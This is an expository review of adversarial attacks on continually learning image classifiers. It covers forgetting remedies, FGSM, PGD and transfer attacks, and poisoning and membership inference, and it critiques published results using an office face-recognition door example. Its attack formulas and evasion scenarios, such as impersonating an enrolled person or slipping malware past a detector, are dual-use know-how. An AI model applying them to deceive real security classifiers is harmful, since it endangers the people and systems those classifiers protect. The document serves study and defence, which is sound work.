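# Attacks on previously learned classes in deployed classifiers: risks to data integrity and privacy

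## How classifiers learn new classes, and what an attacker can do to the old ones

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a list. Most classifiers learn the whole list at once from a fixed set of labelled examples. Others keep learning after release, as the operator adds new classes from time to time and expects the program to keep recognising the old ones. An attacker may try to change such a classifier's answers about its older classes, either by altering an input or by tampering with the data for an update. Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked classifiers of this kind and wrote that the classifiers' weakness "raises profound concerns regarding data integrity and privacy". They measured misclassification, and whether that amounts to a failure of data integrity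 or privacy depends on how those terms are defined and what the attacker can access.

Suppose an office has a face classifier at its door. In January the operator trains it on photographs of forty people, with one class per person. Five people join in February and five more in March, and each time the operator updates the classifier by training the existing network further on the new people's photographs. Each round of training is a stage, and the classifier at the end of a stage is a snapshot, so by the end of March there have been two updates and three snapshots. Ana joined in January, Ben in February and Chloe in March. After the March update, Ana and Ben are old classes, meaning classes learned before the latest stage. The classifier must now tell all fifty people apart without information about when each one joined.

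Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) call this class-incremental learning in *iCaRL* and set three conditions for it. The classifier must learn from examples of different classes that arrive at different times, be competitive at any moment on every class so far, and have memory and computing needs that stay bounded or grow very slowly. The last condition rules out the obvious solution of keeping every photograph and retraining from scratch each month.

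### Why an update damages the old classes

The network stores what it has learned about Ana in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. February's training adjusts the same weights to recognize five new faces, and its objective doesn't include accuracy on Ana. Accuracy on January's staff drops sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can be nearly total. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, adding ten classes at a time without any countermeasure. At the end, every label it predicted came from the last batch. The office equivalent would be a March classifier that labels Ana as somebody who joined in March. This forgetting happens without an attacker, so in an attack experiment, an error that the classifier would have made anyway is not evidence that the attack worked.

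One remedy holds the important weights in place. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training objective. In the February update, EWC minimises

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=L_{\text{Feb}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{Jan}}\big)^2$$

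Here $L_{\text{Feb}}$ is the ordinary loss on February's photographs (the number that training is meant to reduce), $\theta_i$ is one weight, $\theta_i^{\text{Jan}}$ is its value at the end of January, and $\lambda$ sets how much January matters relative to February. The importance $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information matrix and measures how strongly the classifier's output probabilities change when that weight changes. The operator computes it by averaging a squared gradient over January's data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer where the weight matters more. In their tests, making all the springs equally stiff worked badly because it left too little freedom to learn the new task. For longer sequences, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) include one penalty for each past stage in *Three scenarios for continual learning*,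 so the March update would have two penalties. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) still presents EWC with the same importance measure.

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) keeps the network's outputs for old classes steady while letting its weights change. Before the February update, the operator runs the newcomers' photographs through the January snapshot and records the probabilities that it assigns to the forty people on its list. It might give Ben's picture 90% Ana and 10% somebody else. Ben is not on that list, so the identification is wrong, but the probabilities record how January's network responds to a face. The operator then trains the network to identify Ben with the new outputs while keeping the old outputs' probabilities, computed over the original forty people alone, close to the recorded ones. Li and Hoiem first soften both sets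 of probabilities by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 2, their choice, 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%, so small probabilities count for more. The method (LwF for short) needs no January photographs, but Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new images may be a poor sample of the old ones. LwF too remains in use, with the same T, in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026).

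A more direct cure is to keep some old photographs and mix them into each update. Rebuffi and colleagues' method, iCaRL, keeps them in a replay buffer, which holds at most K images (exemplars) divided equally among all classes. With K = 2,000, their setting for CIFAR-100, the office would hold 50 photographs per person in January, 44 in February and 40 in March. The program picks exemplars whose average, in the network's internal features, is close to the average of all that person's photographs. It identifies a visitor as the person whose exemplar average is nearest. iCaRL also uses output matching, as LwF does. The exemplars have to be actual images, because stored features would go out of date as the network changed. In March, the office therefore still has 40 photographs of Ana's face on disk, and the method depends on them. Rebuffi and colleagues mention privacy as a reason some classifiers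 could not store raw data.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, swap the stored photographs for synthetic ones. Alongside the classifier, which they call the solver, they train a generator, a second network that produces images resembling the training data. In February, January's generator produces January-like faces, January's solver labels them, and the new solver trains on the mixture:

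$$L(\theta_i)= r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),y)\big]+(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S(x';\theta_i),S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big]$$

The first term covers real new data $D_i$, the second covers images $x'$ from the previous generator $G_{i-1}$, and $r$ sets the balance between them. Because the previous solver $S(\cdot;\theta_{i-1})$ supplies the labels in the second term, its mistakes become training labels for the next solver. Shin and colleagues recommend the method where privacy concerns prevent access to past data. That seems only partly right, because a generator that can replace Ana's photographs must have captured something of what she looks like, so the privacy gain needs measuring. *Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G* (2025) extends the design from one generator to several.

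### Three versions of the problem

How well these remedies work depends on what the classifier has to infer for itself. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) separates three settings. In task-incremental learning, the classifier is always told which stage an input belongs to. At the office, a badge reader might identify someone as a February starter, which leaves five names to choose from. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the conditions change, as when the same forty people start using a darker entrance. In class-incremental learning, new classes are added and the classifier must choose among all classes, old and new. In the paper's example, an agent first learns cats and dogs, then cows and horses. Only the class-incremental setting requires it to tell a cat from a cow, which it learned in different stages. *Continual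 Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, also distinguishes the settings by whether the classifier is given the task identity and, if not, whether it must infer it.

Van de Ven and colleagues ran many methods through all three settings on Split MNIST (handwritten digits, five stages of two digits each) and Split CIFAR-100 (ten stages of ten classes). The methods that stored real images kept 100 per class. These are some of their final accuracies, in per cent:

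| Method | Split MNIST, task-incremental | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 8.2 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 25.6 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 9.7 |
| Plain replay of stored images | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 37.6 |
| iCaRL | – | – | 92.5 | 37.8 |
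| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 49.8 |

EWC looks excellent in the first column and useless in the third, where 20% is about what a classifier scores if it recognises only the last two digits. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is because penalties can preserve the difference between 0 and 1 while the network learns the difference between 2 and 3, but never make it compare a 1 with a 2, whereas replay does. Generative replay, though, hardly works on colour photographs, at least in its basic form, and faces would probably be no easier. A method that trains a separate generative model for each class got a good result without storing images, reaching 46.8% on Split CIFAR-100, better than iCaRL. Still, an operator who picks one of the familiar remedies for a face classifier has a strong reason to pick one that keeps photographs.

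The setting also limits which wrong answers an attacker can cause. If a badge reader has already narrowed the choice to February's five names, no change to the picture can make the classifier answer "Ana". In class-incremental learning, any name on the list could be the wrong answer.

### Small changes that produce wrong answers

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, at the time of use, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very cheap recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

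$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The image is $x$, its true label is $y$, and $J$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, the direction (brighter or darker) in which the loss rises. FGSM ignores how steep the rise is and moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$. Training changes the weights to bring the loss down; this attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image to push the loss up. An attack that accepts any wrong answer, as this one does, is untargeted. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer. For that, the attacker puts the desired label into the loss and steps downhill, as in the version that Khan and colleagues give:

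$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y_{\text{target}})\big)$$

A linear classifier shows how steps this small can be enough. Suppose it computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and labels an image "Ana" whenever the score is above zero. Moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For a 28 by 28 image, which has 784 pixels, if the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, the score rises by 0.1 × 0.01 × 784 = 0.784. A stranger who scored −0.4 now scores 0.384, and the door opens. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. If every weight is exactly 0.01 in size, the typical shift is about 0.028. The attack also gets stronger as images get larger. At 100 by 100 pixels,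 with the same mean absolute weight, the shift is 10.

For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier of this sort, FGSM finds the most damaging change of a given size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\varepsilon$ = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM works on deep networks too, and one of theirs misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. They argued that deep networks fail because these networks also behave almost linearly. This explanation has held up less well, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. For deep networks, the sum above is best taken as an intuition for how a large number of small changes can add up.

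If the loss surface curves, it makes sense to take several short steps and recompute the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y))\big)$$

with the gradient taken at the current image $x^t$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes (say, no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$), $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the image back whenever a step leaves the allowed region. FGSM is the one-step case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found the final losses tightly bunched. From this they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. For a sense of scale, Kim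 and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, allow a change of 0.3 per pixel on digits and 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, on colour photographs.

### Away from an old class, or into it

Suppose one of January's forty classes belongs to a contractor whom the firm has since barred, and the system alerts a guard when it recognises him. If he can alter the image so that the classifier labels him as anybody else, he has steered an input away from an old class, and the guard is not alerted to a known threat. A malware detector that learns new families every month is exposed to the same kind of attack. An attacker can also steer an input into an old class, as when a stranger alters the image until the classifier labels it "Ana" and walks in under her name.

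These attacks need separate measurements. For the contractor's attack, the experimenter takes images of an old class that the classifier gets right and counts how many it gets wrong under attack. For the stranger's, the experimenter takes images of other people, tries to get them classified as "Ana", and counts how many are. A fall in accuracy on old classes is evidence only about the contractor's attack. The two results may not be close, because with fifty classes the contractor succeeds with any of 49 wrong labels, while the stranger needs one particular label.

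### What the attacker must know and control

FGSM and PGD both need a gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. Khan and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and architecture, and black-box if the attacker needs only its outputs. Many attackers fall between the two. Mądry and colleagues describe one who knows the rough architecture and the training set, and so can prepare the attack on a different network and hope that it transfers. Kim and Lee study a case that monthly updates make possible, where someone gets January's snapshot, perhaps from a discarded device, computes an attack on it and uses that attack in March. January's snapshot has an output for Ana but none for Chloe, so the attacker can use it to target Ana directly but not Chloe.

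All these attackers must also control the image that reaches the classifier. The formulas set each pixel separately, which a person standing in front of a camera can't do. An attacker could set the pixels this way by altering the file between the camera and the classifier, or by uploading a photograph from elsewhere.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training or update data to change what the classifier learns, for instance by adding a mislabelled photograph to the March enrolment batch or the replay buffer. The attacker needs a way to write to the data but may not need to know the weights. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that makes the classifier err only when an input carries a certain pattern, such as a particular pair of glasses, so the attacker must first get at the data and later present the pattern. Unlike an adversarial example, which affects the decision it was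 made for, a poisoned photograph in the replay buffer is used in every later update until somebody removes it, though how much damage it does has to be determined by experiment.

### Integrity and privacy

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A summary in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies names availability, integrity and privacy as the properties an attacker may want to violate. For a classifier that keeps learning, integrity covers two properties, and one can hold without the other. Prediction integrity means that no attacker has steered the classifier's answers. Data integrity means that stored records and training data are correct and that nobody has altered them without authority. Privacy means that others cannot use the classifier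 or its files to learn things they have no right to know about the people on the list.

The stranger who passes as Ana has broken prediction integrity, but Ana's photographs, her enrolment record and the network's weights are unchanged. Khan and colleagues point out that an attack of this kind does not modify the training data. Data integrity fails afterwards, when the door system logs "Ana, 08:14", an entry that the software was authorised to write but that is false. The consequences depend on how the operator handles logging. An operator who keeps no log has no such record to corrupt. If payroll is calculated from the log, Ana gets paid for hours she didn't work. If the operator reuses logged images as training examples, the stranger's face enters April's update under Ana's name, and an attack at the time of use has become a poisoning attack.

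None of this lets the stranger see what is in Ana's photographs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes poisoning as running from data to model, and privacy attacks such as membership inference as running from model to data. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. An attacker who already has a photograph of Ana submits it and checks how confident the classifier's answer is, since networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. The result reveals little when the classifier is for an office door, but if a clinic trained it on its patients, a person may want to hide that they were in the training data. Differential privacy defends against this kind of leak by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a training procedure releases. Attackers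 can also combine the two directions, and Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning made a model markedly more vulnerable to membership inference.

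## Experiments that attack the current version of a classifier

Khan and colleagues based their warning about data integrity and privacy on attacks against the current version of the classifier. They computed and tested each adversarial example on that same version.

### The original experiment

All the images were handwritten digits from MNIST. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers with eight learning methods, using another group's published code and settings. Four of the methods are EWC, LwF, generative replay and iCaRL. A fifth, EWC Online, is a version of EWC that keeps one running penalty instead of one for each past stage. Synaptic intelligence (SI) also protects important weights, but estimates their importance during training. XdG switches off a different part of the network for each stage. The eighth method is a variant of generative replay in which the old solver labels the synthetic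 images with probabilities.

Khan and colleagues ran seven of these methods in two settings: task-incremental learning, with five stages of two digits each, and domain-incremental learning, with two stages of five digits each. They tested only iCaRL in the class-incremental setting, the one that resembles the office door example, starting with two digits and adding one at a time for nine stages in all. They conclude that an attacker can make the classifier mistake any class of any task for a chosen class of any other task. But in a task-incremental test the classifier never considers labels from other stages, so the evidence for that conclusion has to come from one learning method on one set of digits.

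Khan and colleagues used untargeted and targeted forms of FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner (CW), which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. They left CW out of the domain-incremental tests. They repeated every experiment 20 times with different random seeds. Their description of the set-up omits the allowed change per pixel and the number of steps, which makes it hard to compare the attacks.

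### What the numbers in the tables mean

These are some of their results, in per cent, with U for untargeted and T for targeted:

| Setting | Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM, U | FGSM, T | PGD, U | PGD, T | CW, U | CW, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | iCaRL | 90.4 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 27.8 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| Domain-incremental | EWC | 78.6 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | – | – |
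| Task-incremental | EWC | 98.5 | 23.6 | 32.0 | 63.1 | 83.8 | 98.5 | 77.6 |
| Task-incremental | EWC Online | 98.2 | 18.9 | 33.2 | 59.3 | 83.0 | 98.6 | 84.4 |
| Task-incremental | Generative replay | 99.5 | 53.3 | 34.2 | 81.1 | 92.3 | 99.5 | 82.9 |

In their captions, Khan and colleagues describe the attack columns as decreases in accuracy. By that description, the untargeted CW attack on iCaRL would have lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, from 90.4% to 90.3%, yet they present it as a success. The class-incremental entries make sense only as the accuracy remaining after the attack.

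The targeted CW entry of 10.0% supports this. If an attacker makes the classifier label every test image "7", the images that really show a 7 still count as correct. They are about a tenth of the total, so the remaining accuracy is about 10%. The same arithmetic roughly fits the domain-incremental results. If the two stages share five output labels, a perfect targeted attack leaves 20% accuracy, and the targeted FGSM entries for five of the seven methods lie between 18% and 19.1%. Both calculations assume that the experimenters included images of the target digit, which seems likely, though they don't say so.

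Kim and Lee independently attacked the final iCaRL snapshot on Split MNIST. PGD succeeded on 95.3% of the images that the snapshot had classified correctly before the attack. If the 3.7% that Khan and colleagues report is the accuracy after their untargeted PGD attack, down from 90.4%, that attack succeeded on about 96% by the same measure.

The task-incremental table is harder to make sense of. If its entries are decreases in accuracy, EWC Online lost 98.6 points from an accuracy of 98.2%, which is impossible. If they are the accuracy that remains, the untargeted CW attack had no effect on any of the seven methods, although it reduced iCaRL's accuracy to almost zero. The column for that attack may contain a mistake, or the tables may follow different conventions, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell.

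Under either reading of the figures, at least one attack in every row of all three tables lowers the classifier's accuracy by 27.8 percentage points or more, so none of the eight methods was safe. The rankings, however, depend on the reading. Under untargeted FGSM, generative replay is the most resistant method in the task-incremental table if 53.3% is the accuracy that remained, and the least resistant if 53.3 points is the accuracy it lost. Readers also can't tell from that table which attack was the most damaging.

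Accuracy is also only indirect evidence of whether a stranger could pass as Ana. iCaRL's 10.0% accuracy under CW suggests that nearly all the images were classified as the target label, but Khan and colleagues' tables don't include that count.

### Is learning in stages to blame?

Khan and colleagues did not train a network on all ten digits at once, so they had no baseline for their claim that continual learning techniques have a "heightened vulnerability." Ordinary networks also fail under attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers did even though they were never updated.

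Mi, Tang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, made the missing comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on all the classes together and others in five stages of two classes, with plain replay from a buffer of 200 or 5,120 images. They attacked each final network with 20 steps of PGD. They also trained a second set of networks on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training that Khan and colleagues propose as future work. Accuracies are in per cent, over all test images:

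| Training | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once | 91.81 | 0.00 | 79.33 | 50.93 |
| In stages, 200 stored images | 48.80 | 0.27 | 28.18 | 17.86 |
| In stages, 5,120 stored images | 83.34 | 0.08 | 61.88 | 27.28 |

Among the ordinarily trained networks, learning in stages made no visible difference to accuracy under attack, because even the jointly trained network had no accuracy left. An operator who retrained from scratch every time instead of updating monthly would be just as exposed to this attack. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack was 50.93% with joint training and, at best, little more than half of that with training in stages.

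Kim and Lee's results on Split CIFAR-100 support the same conclusion. Direct attacks on the final snapshot succeeded on between 75% and 97% of the images it had classified correctly, depending on the learning method and the attack. The 97% figure is for AutoAttack on GDumb, a method that doesn't really learn in stages because it trains a new network on the stored images whenever it needs one. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that counts as a success if any of them works.

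On Split MNIST, though, Kim and Lee's results varied widely by method. iCaRL failed on 95.3% of images under every attack, while GDumb and two other replay methods, ER-ACE and ER-AML, failed on only 13% to 19%. Those low rates are surprising for undefended networks, since Kim and Lee allowed a change of 0.3 per pixel and Goodfellow and colleagues needed only 0.25. Kim and Lee don't explain the low rates. Still, the rates are evidence against treating iCaRL's high failure rate on digits as typical of class-incremental learning.

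A low success rate can also mean that the attack is poorly suited to the classifier. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that sees each training image once, keeps no replay buffer and stores what it learns as box-shaped regions, each tied to one class. An image gets the label of the region with the highest score. This rule gives FGSM or PGD no useful gradient to follow, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change which region scores highest. For the attack, Cairns and colleagues replaced the rule with a smooth approximation that adds up the scores for each class. PGD then succeeded on 89% to 100% of images across four collections of digits, letters and clothing. A poorly suited attack may not explain Kim and Lee's low figures, since one of the four attacks in AutoAttack needs no gradient.

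Cairns and colleagues also argue that experimenters should always attack the final, deployed model with changes computed on that model. A classifier may look robust because the attack was made for an earlier version, but an attacker who can get the current weights can compute an attack on the current version. Reusing an old attack is a separate threat that needs its own experiments.

### Are older classes easier to attack?

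The most distinctive claim in Khan and colleagues' paper is that tasks learned in the past are more vulnerable than recent ones. If so, Ana would be at greater risk than Chloe because she joined the office earlier, and the risk would grow with every update. The paper supports this claim with plots of accuracy under attack for each task, but gives no summary figure comparing old and new classes and no statistical test.

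For iCaRL, at least, the reported averages leave little room for such a difference. Untargeted FGSM left an average accuracy of 0.5% over nine stages, so the newest stage could have had at most 4.5%, even if all the surviving accuracy belonged to it. Under CW, the same calculation gives at most 0.9%. When an attack removes nearly all accuracy, old and new classes both fail, so a fair comparison needs a weaker attack or a more robust network.

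Experiments that compare attacks on older and newer classes also need controls. Suppose a face classifier learned January's staff first and March's staff later, and an attack on the March snapshot succeeds for 90% of images of January's staff and 70% of images of March's. January's staff might have worse photographs or look more alike. To check, the operator could train one network on everybody at once and attack that. If the 20-point gap remains, the age of the classes didn't cause it. The operator could also compare January and March staff whom the jointly trained network finds equally easy to recognise. A better check is to train again with March's staff first and January's last. If age caused the gap, the attack would then succeed more often on March's staff. In all of these tests, the operator should count only images that the attacked network classified correctly before the attack.

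For ten digits added one at a time, ten training runs are enough to put each digit once in each position. If $S(c,p)$ is the attack success rate on digit $c$ when it arrives in position $p$, and $S_{\text{joint}}(c)$ is the rate for the same digit in the jointly trained network, the effect of position is

$$\Delta(p)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{c}\big[S(c,p)-S_{\text{joint}}(c)\big]$$

Older classes are more vulnerable if $\Delta$ is larger for early positions than for late ones. Khan and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times, so computing time would not have been an obstacle. But they don't report whether the seed changed the order of the digits, and they didn't train a joint network or match digits for difficulty.

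*Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) studied forgetting without any attack, in classifiers that replayed equal numbers of stored images per class. It scored each class by the share of its original accuracy that it had lost. In 12% of updates, the worst-affected class lost much of its accuracy while the best-preserved class became slightly more accurate than when it was first learned. The strongest predictor of forgetting was a mismatch between the stored images and the full original data, measured by how each would adjust the network's last layer. Interference from the new classes seemed to contribute to that mismatch. A class may therefore do badly because of which classes arrived after it. Ten runs that simply rotate the class order might not average out this effect, so using more random orders would be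 safer.

Tamajo and colleagues cite one result that makes Khan and colleagues' claim plausible. Earlier researchers found that the margins of past classes shrink considerably during incremental learning. A margin is roughly how much disturbance the network can absorb before its answer changes, so a smaller margin should make an attack easier. The last layer's known bias towards new classes might also help an attacker who wants to move an image out of an old class, but neither finding comes from measuring attacks.

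On harder images, the closest evidence comes from Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*. They measured how far accuracy under attack on earlier stages falls by the end of training:

$$\text{R-BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(RA_{T,t}-RA_{t,t}\big)$$

Here $RA_{i,j}$ is accuracy on stage $j$ under PGD after the network has learned stage $i$, and $T$ is the last stage. All the networks had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 stored images, the figure was −58.04 points for plain replay and −13.51 for iCaRL. Accuracy under attack on old classes falls as the network learns new ones, and the size of the drop depends greatly on the learning method.

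R-BWT doesn't test Khan and colleagues' claim directly, because it follows the same classes from one snapshot to another, while the claim is about old and new classes in a single snapshot. The number of wrong answers available for each image also grows from one, when the network has learned only the first two classes, to nine at the end, so some of the fall would probably occur even if the network forgot nothing. Cho and colleagues also kept CIFAR-10's original class order, so aeroplanes and cars were always the oldest classes and ships and trucks the newest.

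Ordinary forgetting also complicates these experiments. Cho and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the first ten classes of CIFAR-100 through later stages. With most of the methods they plotted, it collapsed completely after the first stage, with or without an attack.

Forgetting may not fully explain Mi and colleagues' averages. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of correct answers that survive, assuming the network also gets those images right without an attack. For the adversarially trained networks, this share is 64% with joint training, 63% with 200 stored images and, unexpectedly, 44% with 5,120. A network with only 200 stored images has forgotten most of its old classes, so its correct answers come largely from the newest ones, and these survive attack about as often as the joint network's answers. With 5,120 images, the network still recognises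 many old classes, and an attack may easily overturn its correct answers on them.

That would fit Khan and colleagues' claim, but it is inferred from averages over all classes. The newest classes might be easier, or the networks might differ in some other way. None of these studies combines a breakdown by class age with a rotated order and a jointly trained network. Until one does, an operator has good reason to think old classes lose accuracy under attack as updates accumulate, but only weak reason to think age itself makes a correctly recognised class easier to attack.

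### The harm that Khan and colleagues describe

Khan and colleagues say that these attacks create "false memories" in a classifier. The phrase is misleading for an attack made at the time of use, because such an attack doesn't change the classifier unless the operator later trains it on the altered image. Khan and colleagues didn't test the effect of training on altered images.

Their example is a malware detector that keeps learning. An attacker makes "slight modifications of a malware file", which cause "its erroneous classification as benign within an older or current task". This is a serious failure of prediction integrity, like the barred contractor's attack at the office door. The digit experiments make the malware attack credible but don't show how easy it would be, because an attacker can change any pixel of a digit and still have a picture, while a modified malware file must still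 work as malware.

The malware case involves no leak of personal information, and the paper contains no privacy measurements. Khan and colleagues didn't test whether a particular image had been in the training data or try to reconstruct one from the classifier's answers. They also inferred the concern about data integrity from wrong answers.

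## Experiments that reuse an attack after the classifier is updated

An attacker who has only January's snapshot of the office classifier can use it to prepare an altered image, then present the image in March. This is a transfer attack, and the network used to prepare the image is the surrogate. Two studies of transfer between stages counted success differently, and their results seem to conflict. Kim and Lee counted any wrong answer, which is what the barred contractor needs, and found that old attacks keep much of their strength. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, counted only one chosen answer, which is what the stranger posing as Ana needs, and found that existing attacks often fail after an update.

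### Attacks that accept any wrong answer

Kim and Lee altered test images with untargeted attacks on each snapshot and gave the results to the final snapshot. For an attacker who holds snapshot $a$ when the final one is $T$, they define the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{a\to T}=\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{1:a}}\mathbb{1}[f_T(x)=y]\;\mathbb{1}[f_T(x'_a)\neq y]}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{1:a}}\mathbb{1}[f_T(x)=y]}$$

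Here $D_{1:a}$ holds the test images of every class learned by stage $a$, $f_T$ is the final snapshot, $x'_a$ is the altered image, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts only the images that the final snapshot classifies correctly without an attack. If the March version recognises 80 of 100 photographs of January's staff and the attack makes it misclassify 56 of those 80, the rate is 0.70.

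These are some of the results on Split-CIFAR100, with ten stages and a change of at most 8/255 per pixel:

| Learning method | Attack | Made on 1st snapshot | Made on 9th snapshot | Made on 10th snapshot (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | FGSM | 0.697 | 0.822 | 0.836 |
| iCaRL | AutoAttack | 0.648 | 0.663 | 0.928 |
| GDumb | FGSM | 0.701 | 0.972 | 0.802 |
| GDumb | AutoAttack | 0.110 | 0.727 | 0.968 |
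| ER-ACE | FGSM | 0.836 | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| ER-ACE | AutoAttack | 0.443 | 0.487 | 0.862 |
| ER-AML | FGSM | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.745 |
| ER-AML | AutoAttack | 0.273 | 0.375 | 0.835 |

With iCaRL, an FGSM attacker whose snapshot is nine updates old succeeds at 0.697, against 0.836 for a direct attack. (In their text Kim and Lee attribute this pair of figures to GDumb, but in their table it belongs to iCaRL.)

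An owner can't use the difference between those two figures to measure how much nine updates reduced the attack's success, because the test images differ. The first column covers only the ten oldest classes and the last covers all 100. If a direct attack on the ten oldest classes alone had a success rate of 0.95, the updates would have lowered it by about 0.25, but if the rate was 0.75, they would have lowered it by only about 0.05. Kim and Lee don't report the success rate of that direct attack. The mismatch may also explain how an ER-ACE attack made on the first snapshot can do better than a direct one. It probably can't explain GDumb's 0.972 from the ninth snapshot, because that snapshot covers 90 of the 100 classes, and Kim and Lee don't explain that result.

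AutoAttack is the strongest direct attack in every row of the table, yet it transfers worst from the first snapshot. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) offers a likely reason. It distinguishes attacks that push an image as far as possible into the wrong class from attacks that look for the smallest change that works, and the first kind is more likely to succeed on another network. AutoAttack stops at the first altered image that succeeds, and one of its four component attacks looks for small changes, so its images may lie just past the old snapshot's boundary, which later updates move. FGSM always uses the largest change allowed. An owner who tested old attacks with AutoAttack alone could therefore underestimate the danger.

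Old attacks did much worse on handwritten digits, except against iCaRL. FGSM images made from the first of five snapshots had a success rate of 0.774 against iCaRL's final version, compared with 0.953 for a direct attack. For the other three methods, the rates from the first snapshot were between 0.020 and 0.087, though these methods also resisted most direct attacks on digits. Kim and Lee's conclusion that continual learning methods are highly susceptible to old attacks therefore rests mainly on the colour photographs. They also didn't test random changes of the same size. A classifier that has partly forgotten an old class may recognise some of its images by only a narrow margin, and almost any change could make it misclassify them.

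### Why an old attack still works

Kim and Lee's explanation is that successive snapshots have similar weights, so a change that raised the loss in January tends to raise it in March. They add that the loss surface gets steeper with each stage, so the same change has a larger effect.

The linear classifier described earlier shows how the two parts combine. Suppose it alerts the guard whenever a score is above zero, and the contractor's photograph scores 0.4. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and changes of 0.1 per pixel, as before, an attack computed on January's weights lowers January's score by 0.784, which takes it below zero. By March some weights have changed sign, and at those pixels the same change now raises the score. If 70% of the signs still agree, the score falls by only 0.784 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.314, so the contractor scores 0.086 and the guard gets an alert. If March's weights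 are also twice as large, while the unaltered photograph still scores 0.4, the fall doubles to 0.627 and the attack works again.

Kim and Lee compared each digit snapshot with the final one by the angle between their weights and by how similarly their internal features arrange the same images. Attacks from more similar snapshots carried over better. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) had similarly reported that adversarial examples made after one pass through the training data kept some of their strength against the same network after later passes. But Kim and Lee's later snapshots were both more similar to the final one and tested on more classes, so the correlation doesn't establish that similarity made the attacks carry over better.

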